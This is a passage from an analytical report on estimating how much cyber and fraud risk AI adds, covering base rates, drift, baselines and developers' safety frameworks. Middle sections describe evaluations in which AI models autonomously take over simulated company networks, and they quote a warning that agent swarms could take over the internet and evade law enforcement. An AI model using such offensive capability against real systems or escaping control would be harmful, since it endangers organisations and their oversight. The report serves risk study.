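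Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed incidents since April 2024. Of these, 15 used the mandatory form item for material incidents and 26 used a voluntary one. The SEC clarified in May 2024 that the mandatory item was only for material incidents, and companies appear to have moved other disclosures to the voluntary item since. An analyst who counted only mandatory filings could mistake this shift for a fall in attacks. The series also may not last, because five financial trade associations asked the SEC in April 2026 to abolish the disclosure requirement or narrow it significantly (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*).

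An insurance deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays, creates a dollar threshold below which losses may go unrecorded. If ten firms each lose $40,000 and each has a $50,000 deductible, the insurer pays nothing and may never learn of the losses. If AI raised each loss by half, to $60,000, the insurer would receive ten claims and pay $10,000 on each. Losses would have grown by 50%, but the claims data would seem to show a new type of crime. A fraud whose typical cost quadrupled from $5,000 to $20,000 would still be missing from the data. Because such thresholds remove small losses, they also make the average harm per successful attack look too high.

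One remedy is to record near misses, which are failures that someone caught before they did harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) cites aviation's confidential reporting system as a mature example and finds that healthcare AI and content moderation have less standardised equivalents.

### Disasters that leave no observers

The most extreme case of missing data is a disaster that leaves no one to study it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that observers can't find in their own past any disaster that would have prevented them from existing, so the historical record would make such disasters look rarer than they are.

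Their simplest model involves a supervolcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period. If it happens, humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. An eruption occurs on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption, so 550 planets still have observers, and only 50 of these, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. With P for the chance of the disaster and Q for the chance of surviving it, the general formula is:

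share of surviving worlds with a past disaster = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This share falls towards zero as Q does, however large P is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly cause extinction. The bias is weaker where other evidence exists. For example, astronomers can count asteroids that haven't hit the Earth.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical rate needs no such correction. A more dangerous world would probably have ended by now, so a long history of survival is evidence that deadly disasters are rare, and this evidence cancels out the bias.

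For example, suppose the chance of an eruption is 50% per period in a dangerous world and 10% in a safer one, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption in both. After ten periods, humanity's survival favours the safer world by about 154 to 1. If geologists then find traces of exactly one eruption, that finding is about four times as likely in the dangerous world, given that humanity survived. Together, the evidence favours the safer world by about 40 to 1. Getting one head in ten coin tosses would favour a 10% chance of heads over a 50% chance by exactly the same ratio.

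Thomas also explains why ordinary survivorship bias is different. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing about the diet, because some people on it would reach 100 even if it were unhealthy. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. An incident catalogue that leaves out failures is like the group of centenarians, so Thomas's argument doesn't remove the bias in catalogues.

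The dispute isn't entirely settled. Thomas assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers there are, and expects this to be controversial. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts that the bias exists but estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's future habitability by a factor of only 10 to 100, which still leaves at least millions of years.

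Whoever is right, the argument matters only for disasters that would probably leave no observers. In the model, the true chance of a disaster is at most 1/Q times the historical estimate, where Q is humanity's chance of surviving it. If Q is 99%, the correction is at most about 1%. An attack that killed 50 people, roughly California's threshold, would leave almost everyone alive to record it.

Even for human-made disasters that could cause extinction, there is little historical data to correct. Ćirković and colleagues acknowledge that we can generally learn little about such hazards from the distant past. If biotechnology had carried a 1% risk of extinction every year for the past fifty years, humanity would still have had about a 60% chance of surviving to the present.

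## How quickly does a base rate go out of date?

Even a complete catalogue of incidents would describe only the past. Companies close security holes and criminals change their methods, so a rate that was accurate five years ago may be badly wrong now. Base-rate drift is this change over time in the true frequency or severity of incidents.

Suppose a catalogue contains every incident of some type, and the number has fallen by 20% a year as security improved.

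| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6, without AI | 6, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 80 | 64 | 51 | 41 | 33 | 49 |

Incidents averaged 67 a year over the first five years, but if the decline continues, there should be only 33 in the sixth. A new AI system then raises that number by half, to 49. An analyst who used the five-year average as the baseline would see a drop of 18 incidents, although AI had added 16. An analyst who used the fifth year's 41 would see an increase of 8, half the real one.

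When incidents are becoming more common, using a historical average instead overstates the risk that AI adds. If incidents grew by 20% a year from 100 in the first year, the five-year average would be 149, but there would be 249 in the sixth year even without AI. Anyone who used the average as the base rate would wrongly attribute 100 incidents to AI.

The faster a base rate changes, the sooner an average of past years becomes useless. If the rate falls 5% a year, the five-year average is about 17% too high for the following year. If it falls 20% a year, the average is about twice the right number. Using fewer years reduces this error but leaves fewer incidents to count. Chance alone would typically move a yearly count of 41 by about six in either direction, but the five-year average by less than four. The average is therefore more precise than the yearly count, but more misleading because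 it includes older years. Projecting the trend forward avoids the error from using older years only if the trend continues.

### Four causes of drift

Each cause of drift affects different terms of the expected-harm formula.

| What changes | Example | Terms that move most |
|---|---|---|
| Defences | Companies fix security holes faster | Chance of success |
| Attackers | Cheap tools let less skilled people attack | Attempts, chance of success |
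| Targets | More people keep their savings in online accounts | Attempts, harm per success |
| Payoff | Criminals find an easier way to collect ransoms | Attempts, harm per success |

The divisions aren't strict. Backups are a defence, for example, but they mostly reduce the harm from a successful ransomware attack.

Because the three terms multiply, a rise in one can hide a fall in another. If attempts double while better defences halve the chance of success, the expected harm stays the same. An analyst who expects a flat record to stay flat is assuming that the two trends will keep cancelling out.

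In 2026 the tools available to attackers changed within months. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes tests by the security firm XBOW. By August, mid-priced AI models could do most of the moderately complex hacking tasks they had struggled with six months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5 had missed 40% of the vulnerabilities in XBOW's tests, and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. Cheap models also let attackers try the same task many times. A base rate for attacks by unskilled criminals could therefore be out of date even if it comes from 2025, although XBOW's tests didn't measure actual crimes.

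### Drift before AI

Payment card fraud is a well-documented example from before modern AI. British banks switched to chip-and-PIN cards in the mid-2000s, which made cards much harder to copy. *Fraud: The Facts 2011*, published by the industry body Financial Fraud Action UK, reports the fraud losses that followed.

| Fraud losses on British cards | 2004 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £130m | £170m | £48m |
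| Purchases online, by phone or by mail | £151m | £328m | £227m |
| All card fraud | £505m | £610m | £365m |

Counterfeit fraud rose at first because the cards still had a magnetic stripe, which criminals could copy and use in countries without chip readers. Fraud committed abroad on British cards grew from £93 million in 2004 to £230 million in 2008. Meanwhile, losses on remote purchases more than doubled. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because people were shopping online more.

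The United States introduced chip cards about a decade after Britain. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. An American analyst in 2015 could have predicted this shift better from Britain's experience than from an average of America's own past. A less familiar reference class can be more useful if it has already been through the same change.

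Ross Anderson and colleagues estimated the costs of cybercrime as a whole in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012) and again in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). Between the two studies, phones replaced PCs as the main consumer device and many services moved to the cloud. Payment fraud more than doubled in value but fell slightly as a share of all payments, because people made many more electronic payments. The 2012 rate of payment fraud per pound spent would therefore have been a fairly good baseline for 2019, though the 2012 total would have been a poor one.

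The rough cost of each broad category of crime also changed little. In both studies, a typical citizen lost a few hundred dollars or euros a year to tax and welfare fraud, tens of dollars or euros to payment fraud, and less than one dollar or euro to purely computer-based crimes. But by 2019 the researchers had to add new crimes, including business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier to trick a company into sending them money. Base rates for broad categories therefore seem to stay accurate for longer than those for specific methods, but AI misuse assessments usually need the specific ones.

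### Displacement and defenders' reactions

The card figures partly reflect displacement, in which attackers respond to better defences by moving to softer targets. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, half against firms that are about to install a new security control and half against firms that aren't. With a 5% chance of success everywhere, 50 attempts succeed. The control then cuts the chance of success to 1% at the protected firms. If the attackers carry on as before, 30 attempts will succeed. If they all switch to the unprotected firms, the number will return to 50.

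In the second case, the protected firms have no incidents and the others have twice as many as before. The protected firms avoid incidents partly because criminals have easier victims. If AI made well-defended networks almost as easy to attack as neglected ones, these firms could see far more attacks even if the number of criminals didn't grow. Displacement is often incomplete, however. Total card fraud in Britain was lower in 2010 than in 2004, so chip cards didn't simply move the same losses elsewhere.

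Defenders also react to attackers, and sometimes to a forecast alone, so a base rate depends on the threat it is being used to predict. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had since issued patches at record rates, and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks.

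In November, according to Martin (2026), the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, but experts still hadn't seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless expected a surge in the coming months.

The missing surge doesn't prove that AI adds little risk. Defenders may have fixed the holes before criminals could use them, or the attacks may be under way and not yet noticed. Suppose AI would raise an attack's chance of success from 5% to 8% against existing defences, but firms patch faster and bring it back down to 5%, so the incident record stays flat. AI adds 30 successes per 1,000 attempts if defences stay fixed and none once firms have responded, though they have had to spend more on security. Both figures are legitimate measures of marginal risk, but only the first indicates what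 could happen if firms stopped patching.

### Scarce experts as a limit on past attacks

Past incidents are a particularly poor guide to future risk if AI removes a constraint that limited past attacks. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that AI is removing such a constraint on states' cyber operations. Officials and theorists have long described cyber weapons as strategic, but attackers have almost always used them for narrower, tactical purposes and rarely achieved broad or lasting effects.

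Sulmeyer blames three limits on attackers. They couldn't confidently predict what their operations would do, had to work within complex secrecy rules, and couldn't assemble enough experts to run sophisticated attacks at scale. Sulmeyer considers the shortage of experts the most important limit and expects AI agents, which can pursue a goal with some autonomy, to relieve it.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine fits this account. Many experts expected a sweeping cyber offensive in 2022, but cyberattacks played a relatively modest role. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) links this to the months of planning and thousands of hours of labour that sophisticated attacks take.

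Suppose a state has 100,000 hours of expert labour a year and each operation takes 5,000 hours, so it can carry out at most 20 operations a year, however many vulnerable targets there are. If AI does nine tenths of the work, the limit rises to 200. The historical rate of 20 a year reflected the size of the workforce, so it would be a poor forecast of what the state could do with AI. It would still be a reasonable baseline without AI if the workforce stayed the same size.

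Other limits may then restrict the number of operations. If secrecy rules allow only 40 a year, the number will double instead of growing tenfold. Sulmeyer doesn't expect AI to ease all three limits equally, so forecasters have to identify which one will restrict operations next.

The argument is also weaker for crimes that never needed experts. A shortage of skilled hackers can't explain how often simple scams happened in the past, so removing that shortage shouldn't change their frequency much. AI also doesn't have to change what attackers want to make a base rate out of date. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

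### The 32-step network attack exercise

If AI can replace scarce experts, it should be able to carry out a long attack without an expert's help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability with a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

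Anterola and colleagues collected results for models released since 2024 and found no full completions by any model from before 2026. The first came in April 2026.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
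| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o had a smaller computing budget than the others. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since a model that succeeds twice could have a true success rate anywhere between 3% and 56%. Results also depend on the version tested, since Mythos Preview had three completions in April and a newer version later had six. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports three completions in ten attempts for GPT-5.5.

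In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, and both of the April models then substantially exceeded the new trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions that some sceptics, who thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities, pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. But two companies reaching a similar level in the same month makes the jump harder to dismiss as a fluke.

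AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier exercises.

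This strongly supports the claim that AI can do work that once needed experts. It also fits *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which found that the AI of April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 did.

### Why exercise success is not an incident rate

In The Last Ones, the attacker starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and setting off alarms has no consequences. Zero Energy is more realistic because its computers have automated protection. But *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways it was still easier to attack than a well-defended company. There was no security team to respond, AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services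 without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse.

Other limitations may make the results understate the risk. AISI believes the models could do better with a larger budget or human guidance, and it did not measure how much they could help a human attacker.

Even a perfectly realistic exercise would measure only part of the chance of success. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 intrusions a year and get into 5% of the networks. An AI system takes over 60% of those, and security staff stop four fifths of the takeovers before they cause harm. That leaves six harmful incidents, or 0.6% of attempts. The number of attempts has to come from another source, because an exercise can't measure how many people will try.

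The rise from zero to 60% isn't the uplift either, because the zero is the result for earlier AI models working alone, and human criminals were already taking over company networks. If people succeeded in 30% of the networks they entered, with everything else the same, there would be three harmful incidents without AI and six with it. To estimate uplift from the exercise, an analyst needs to know how human attackers would perform on the same network.

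### Will established security controls keep working?

Whether these abilities lead to more harm depends largely on ordinary defences. Security specialists interviewed in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think established methods can control most of the danger. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne takes the recent hacks by AI agents seriously, but rejects the idea that an AI able to hack everything would therefore control everything. Matt Hartman, a former American cybersecurity official, recommends monitoring agents, restricting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour. Anthropic's chief executive warned that a swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. A former head of the NCSC dismissed this warning because it didn't explain how the swarm would persist or escape law enforcement.

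These objections mostly concern extreme scenarios and AI systems acting on their own, so they don't contradict Sulmeyer. Expert labour could become plentiful while good security kept most attacks from succeeding. If attempts rose tenfold and the chance of success fell from 5% to 0.5%, the number of successful attacks wouldn't change. The disagreement is over whether defences can improve that fast.

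The evidence so far is mixed. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from four large AI companies reached real-world systems, and Martin reports that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Established controls could have prevented many of these intrusions, but the organisations evidently hadn't applied them well enough. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI-enabled attacks to grow because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. Zero Energy followed many recommended practices, but the two newest models still broke into it every time. However, it lacked the human response team that many large companies use to catch intruders who get past other defences.

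Safeguards on commercial AI services may delay the effect on crime, but they don't protect against models whose weights anyone can download. AISI found that these open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks in 2025, and that the gap has since narrowed. If the lag stayed the same as in 2025, open-weight models would reach the level of the Zero Energy results during 2027. But AISI cautions that its findings don't predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, let alone later jumps.

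NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) concludes that progress in AI has changed the risk calculation for every organisation. According to *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, by the British security vendor fromIT, the agency considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. Such an analysis would then stay useful for about a year. Base rates for broad categories such as payment fraud may last longer, especially when measured as a share of all payments.

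## Should the baseline be a world without AI or a world with today's models?

Current estimates of cybercrime or fraud already include crimes committed with AI, so an analyst has to decide whether the baseline should include them too. If the baseline is a world without AI, marginal risk is the harm that AI as a whole adds, whereas if the baseline includes the models already available, it is the harm that one more model adds.

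Suppose a type of fraud would cost $10 billion a year without AI. The models released so far have raised the cost to $15 billion, and a new one would raise it to $16 billion. The marginal risk is $6 billion against the pre-AI baseline and $1 billion against the post-AI baseline. A government that wants to know what AI is costing the public needs the $6 billion figure. A company deciding whether to release the new model may care more about the $1 billion figure, because it can't undo its competitors' releases by holding back its own.

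Koessler and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that it is unclear whether a baseline with current AI should include the company's own earlier models or only competitors' models. If the company's own models caused $3 billion of the earlier increase, leaving them out of the baseline would raise the company's marginal risk from $1 billion to $4 billion.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they used. Without a specified baseline, a statement that a model adds little risk could mean either that AI hardly helps attackers or that other models already help them just as much.

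The paper recommends that developers state their baseline and disclose more about the factors that affect risk. It also recommends that they prepare to reduce the total risk from AI by the time it becomes unacceptably high. That requires tracking the total, which a series of post-AI comparisons doesn't provide unless someone adds up the results.

### How small increases add up

The paper's main concern about post-AI baselines is that every model could look safe compared with the ones before it while the combined risk became unacceptable. For example, if a type of attack causes $10 billion of harm a year without AI and each new model raises the previous total by 10%, each increase could look acceptable even as the total kept growing.

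| Models released | Yearly harm | Added by the latest model | Added by all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0bn | – | – |
| 1 | $11.0bn | $1.0bn | $1.0bn |
| 2 | $12.1bn | $1.1bn | $2.1bn |
| 3 | $13.3bn | $1.2bn | $3.3bn |
| 5 | $16.1bn | $1.5bn | $6.1bn |
| 10 | $25.9bn | $2.4bn | $15.9bn |

After ten releases, the harm is 2.6 times what it was, although no model added more than 10%. A rule against releasing any model that adds more than 15% would not have blocked any of them. An absolute limit helps only if the baseline stays fixed. A limit of $3 billion in added harm would block the third model if measured against a pre-AI baseline, but with a post-AI baseline it would block nothing until the thirteenth, by which time the harm would have more than tripled.

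Real increases may not compound like this. If each model added a fixed $1 billion, ten models would double the harm. If they all helped attackers in the same way, the later ones might add almost nothing. Better defences could also offset part of the rise. But a developer that measures only how much its latest model adds can't tell which of these is happening.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers mostly express acceptable risk as limits on what a model can do, so they may have no limit on total harm for a gradual rise to breach. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

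Several parties can also cause a large harm together even though each one's marginal contribution is small. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) gives the example of a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could correctly argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

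The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects that developers use the concept of marginal risk to justify unacceptable risks. It argues that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A reply gives a counterexample in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and there is a 10% chance that whichever gets there first has made its AI safe. If the developers' chances are independent, the total risk is about 89%. With only two developers it would be 86%, so the third adds about 3 percentage points, a thirtieth of the total. The arithmetic is right, but the example also supports the post's complaint, because all three developers could cite the same 3 points while together creating an 89% risk.

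### The case for a post-AI baseline

If attackers can already get an equivalent model elsewhere, withholding a new one prevents little harm and denies its benefits to everyone else. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, and AI raises their chance of success from 5% to 8%. With the new model available, 80 attempts succeed. If the developer withholds it and the people behind 90% of the attempts switch to an equivalent, 77 still succeed, so withholding the model prevents only three of the 30 successes that AI adds.

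The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by an industry body, gives other reasons not to fix the baseline at a past date. A careful developer could fall behind less careful ones, and might not be able to keep to the old standard without industry-wide rules. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a fixed baseline doesn't account for those changes. The report also warns that small increases in risk can build up if the baseline keeps moving, which it calls "risk creep".

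How much harm withholding prevents depends on what attackers would do instead. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold if a developer is to weaken its protections against misuse without raising the total risk:

- Attackers know about the other model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. For example, a terrorist might use a famous model because they don't know that a more capable one exists, and an attacker could combine two models with different strengths. The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, a second chatbot with the same fault will expose more people to it.

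The developer also has to know that the competitor's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. Outsiders usually know less about a model than its maker does, and even Anthropic hadn't yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 had passed one of the company's capability thresholds when it released the model in May 2025. Open-weight models are easier to compare because anyone can download and test them.

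A baseline that changes with competitors' models also gives the least careful company influence over everyone else's standards. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths. They find similar reasoning in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a widely studied virus may add little risk, but those laboratories operate under strict regulation. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also include the models they expect competitors to release, each could act recklessly because it expects the others to do so.

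### What developers' frameworks say

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had each published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table compares four of the six.

| Developer and version | What it compares a model with | How competitors' models matter |
|---|---|---|
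| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools available in 2021, for biological and chemical risks | May adjust safeguards, under conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A world without generative AI, for cyberattacks | May adjust security if similar public models have weaker security |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (replaced in February 2026) | A fixed 2023 baseline | May lower safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
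| Meta, February 2025 | Existing tools, including other leading models | Part of the threshold itself |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses both kinds of baseline. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so a competitor's release can't affect the comparison. But when OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, they count other companies' models as part of the baseline risk. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own safeguards. It must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other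 developer.

Anterola and colleagues observe that OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks describe what a model can do without naming a baseline for comparison. Google DeepMind's threshold does name one, so the same evidence could show that a model has crossed OpenAI's "High" threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

OpenAI's wording may soon change. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still applied the Preparedness Framework when it classed Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" cyber threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, also keeps the 2021 comparison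 for biological and chemical risks.

The other companies have changed their wording too. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether similar organisations adopted them, but it removed that sentence in September. It still describes some measures as effective only if the whole industry adopts them. Anthropic moved the other way. Its original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", while the October 2024 version contained the broader clause in the table. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, has no cyber threshold, so it offers no baseline for cyberattacks.

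Meta has the strictest test for attributing harm to a model. Its "critical" threshold applies only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would meet the test. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

Laws could limit these choices. Under California's frontier AI law, a developer can't discount dangerous information just because a competitor's model also provides it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let developers take open models into account when they decide how well to secure their own. Williams and colleagues think it's less clear whether developers may also do this when they choose safeguards against harmful use.

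### Old records or AI-contaminated ones?

Recent incident records suit a post-AI baseline because they reflect the models already in use. A pre-AI baseline is harder to estimate because nobody can observe the present without AI. Records from before modern AI reflect the defences and attackers of that time, and recent records already include attacks carried out with AI.

Even the date of the last AI-free records is debatable. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, while *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* gives "2023-level technology" as an example of a pre-AI world. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so records from 2023 could already contain some AI-assisted crime.

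Suppose an analyst in 2026 has complete records for two types of crime. Without AI, one type would have become rarer since 2021 and the other more common. AI has so far added 30 incidents a year to each, and the next model would add 15 more.

| Incidents a year | 2021 record | 2026 without AI | 2026 record | With the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime that was becoming rarer | 100 | 60 | 90 | 105 |
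| Crime that was becoming more common | 100 | 160 | 190 | 205 |

AI adds 45 incidents in total for each crime. An analyst who treats the 2026 record as a world without AI estimates only 15 for each, which is the number the next model adds. Using the 2021 record as the baseline gives an estimate of 5 for the first crime and 105 for the second.

The recent record therefore gives an underestimate whenever AI has raised the number of incidents so far, while the old record can err in either direction. If defenders had used AI to prevent more incidents than criminals caused with it, the recent record would give an overestimate. Comparing the two records doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't separate AI's effect from that of other changes. The first crime fell from 100 incidents to 90 because other changes removed 40 while AI added 30, but the same fall could have happened without AI.

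Subtracting a baseline that already includes harm from AI underestimates how much harm AI adds. Anterola and colleagues label an early 2026 estimate of global cybercrime costs, $500 billion a year, as a "no-AI" baseline, but some of that harm probably involved AI. Suppose AI had already raised the total by 10%, from about $455 billion to $500 billion, and new models then raised it to $550 billion. Subtracting $500 billion from $550 billion would give $50 billion as the harm AI added, but the true figure would be about $95 billion.

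But Anterola and colleagues estimate the proportional effect of AI and apply it to the baseline. In this example, AI raises the harm by 21% compared with a world without it. Applying 21% to the $500 billion gives $105 billion, which is slightly too high. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in the $500 billion, but it would matter more if AI accounted for a third or half of recorded harm.

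Nobody knows what share of recorded crimes involved AI, partly because victims often can't tell whether a criminal used it. If criminals' use of AI keeps growing, each new year of records will be a worse guide to crime in a world without AI, while the last AI-free records get older.

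## How have recent cyber risk assessments chosen their comparison cases?

Every incident belongs to many reference classes, and each class can give a different base rate. A manufacturer estimating its risk of a ransomware attack next year could compare itself with every firm in the country, with other manufacturers, or with manufacturers that run the same outdated remote-access software. In this invented example, the estimate ranges from 1% to 10%.

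| Reference class | Firms | Attacked last year | Base rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Manufacturers | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 2% to 4% |
| Manufacturers with the same software | 20 | 2 | 10% | 1% to 32% |

The narrowest class resembles the firm most closely, but it contains only two attacks, so its rate is very uncertain. More data would reduce that uncertainty but wouldn't settle which class to use, because the firm belongs to all three. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that it affects versions of all the main interpretations of probability, not just frequency-based ones.

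Because marginal risk scales with the baseline, an analyst who wanted a particular answer could often find a defensible class that gave it.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

The research organisation SaferAI chose narrow classes for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), defining each scenario by an attacker, a target and a method. It ranked attackers on a five-level scale, from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It took the targets from American and British lists of critical infrastructure sectors and worked out the methods with cybersecurity experts.

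This gave far too many combinations to model, so the researchers favoured attacks that had been common in the past. They dropped combinations that seemed unrealistic or closely duplicated others, and those where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. The nine remaining scenarios include phishing by hobbyists, ransomware against small and large firms, sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites, and espionage by states.

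The researchers gathered figures for the baselines from the press, government agencies, police forces and security vendors. One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline, and the researchers usually accepted the expert's suggestions. They acknowledge that a reviewer who sees a finished model may stay too close to its numbers. Asking several experts to build their own models and then reconcile them would avoid this but cost more.

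They compared this baseline with a world in which every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI and can get around its safeguards, while defenders don't improve. Real criminals adopt tools unevenly and defenders respond, so the comparison probably overstates the harm that a given level of AI ability would add.

### A baseline for small-business ransomware

SaferAI's researchers published one baseline in full. In it, the attackers are gangs of about ten people who work as "affiliates", carrying out attacks with ransomware supplied by a larger criminal group. They get in through known security holes in internet-facing software, then steal and encrypt the victim's data, a tactic known as double extortion. Their victims have 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

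| Parameter | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 | Press and vendor figures, 2023–2025 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Staffing assumptions; victim counts and court records, 2020–2025 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Given only for each step | Judgement, with vendor surveys, mostly 2024–2025 |
| Average ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 | Vendor surveys and payment data, 2023–2025 |
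| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5m | Vendor survey, 2025 |

Multiplied together, the most likely values give a baseline of about $102 million a year.

No source has a count of gangs of this kind, so the researchers started by assuming there were 700 affiliates worldwide, based on the roughly 190 that the LockBit ransomware group had at its peak. They assumed that about 200 of these were gangs of the right size and that 40% of those attacked firms of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of the remaining 80 gangs used double extortion and that 29% of those got in through security holes, which leaves about nine.

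The double extortion figure comes from a 2023 article. Sources from 2024 and 2025 found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Data theft isn't quite the same as double extortion, because some gangs now steal data without encrypting anything, but using 83% would have doubled the number of gangs and therefore the baseline.

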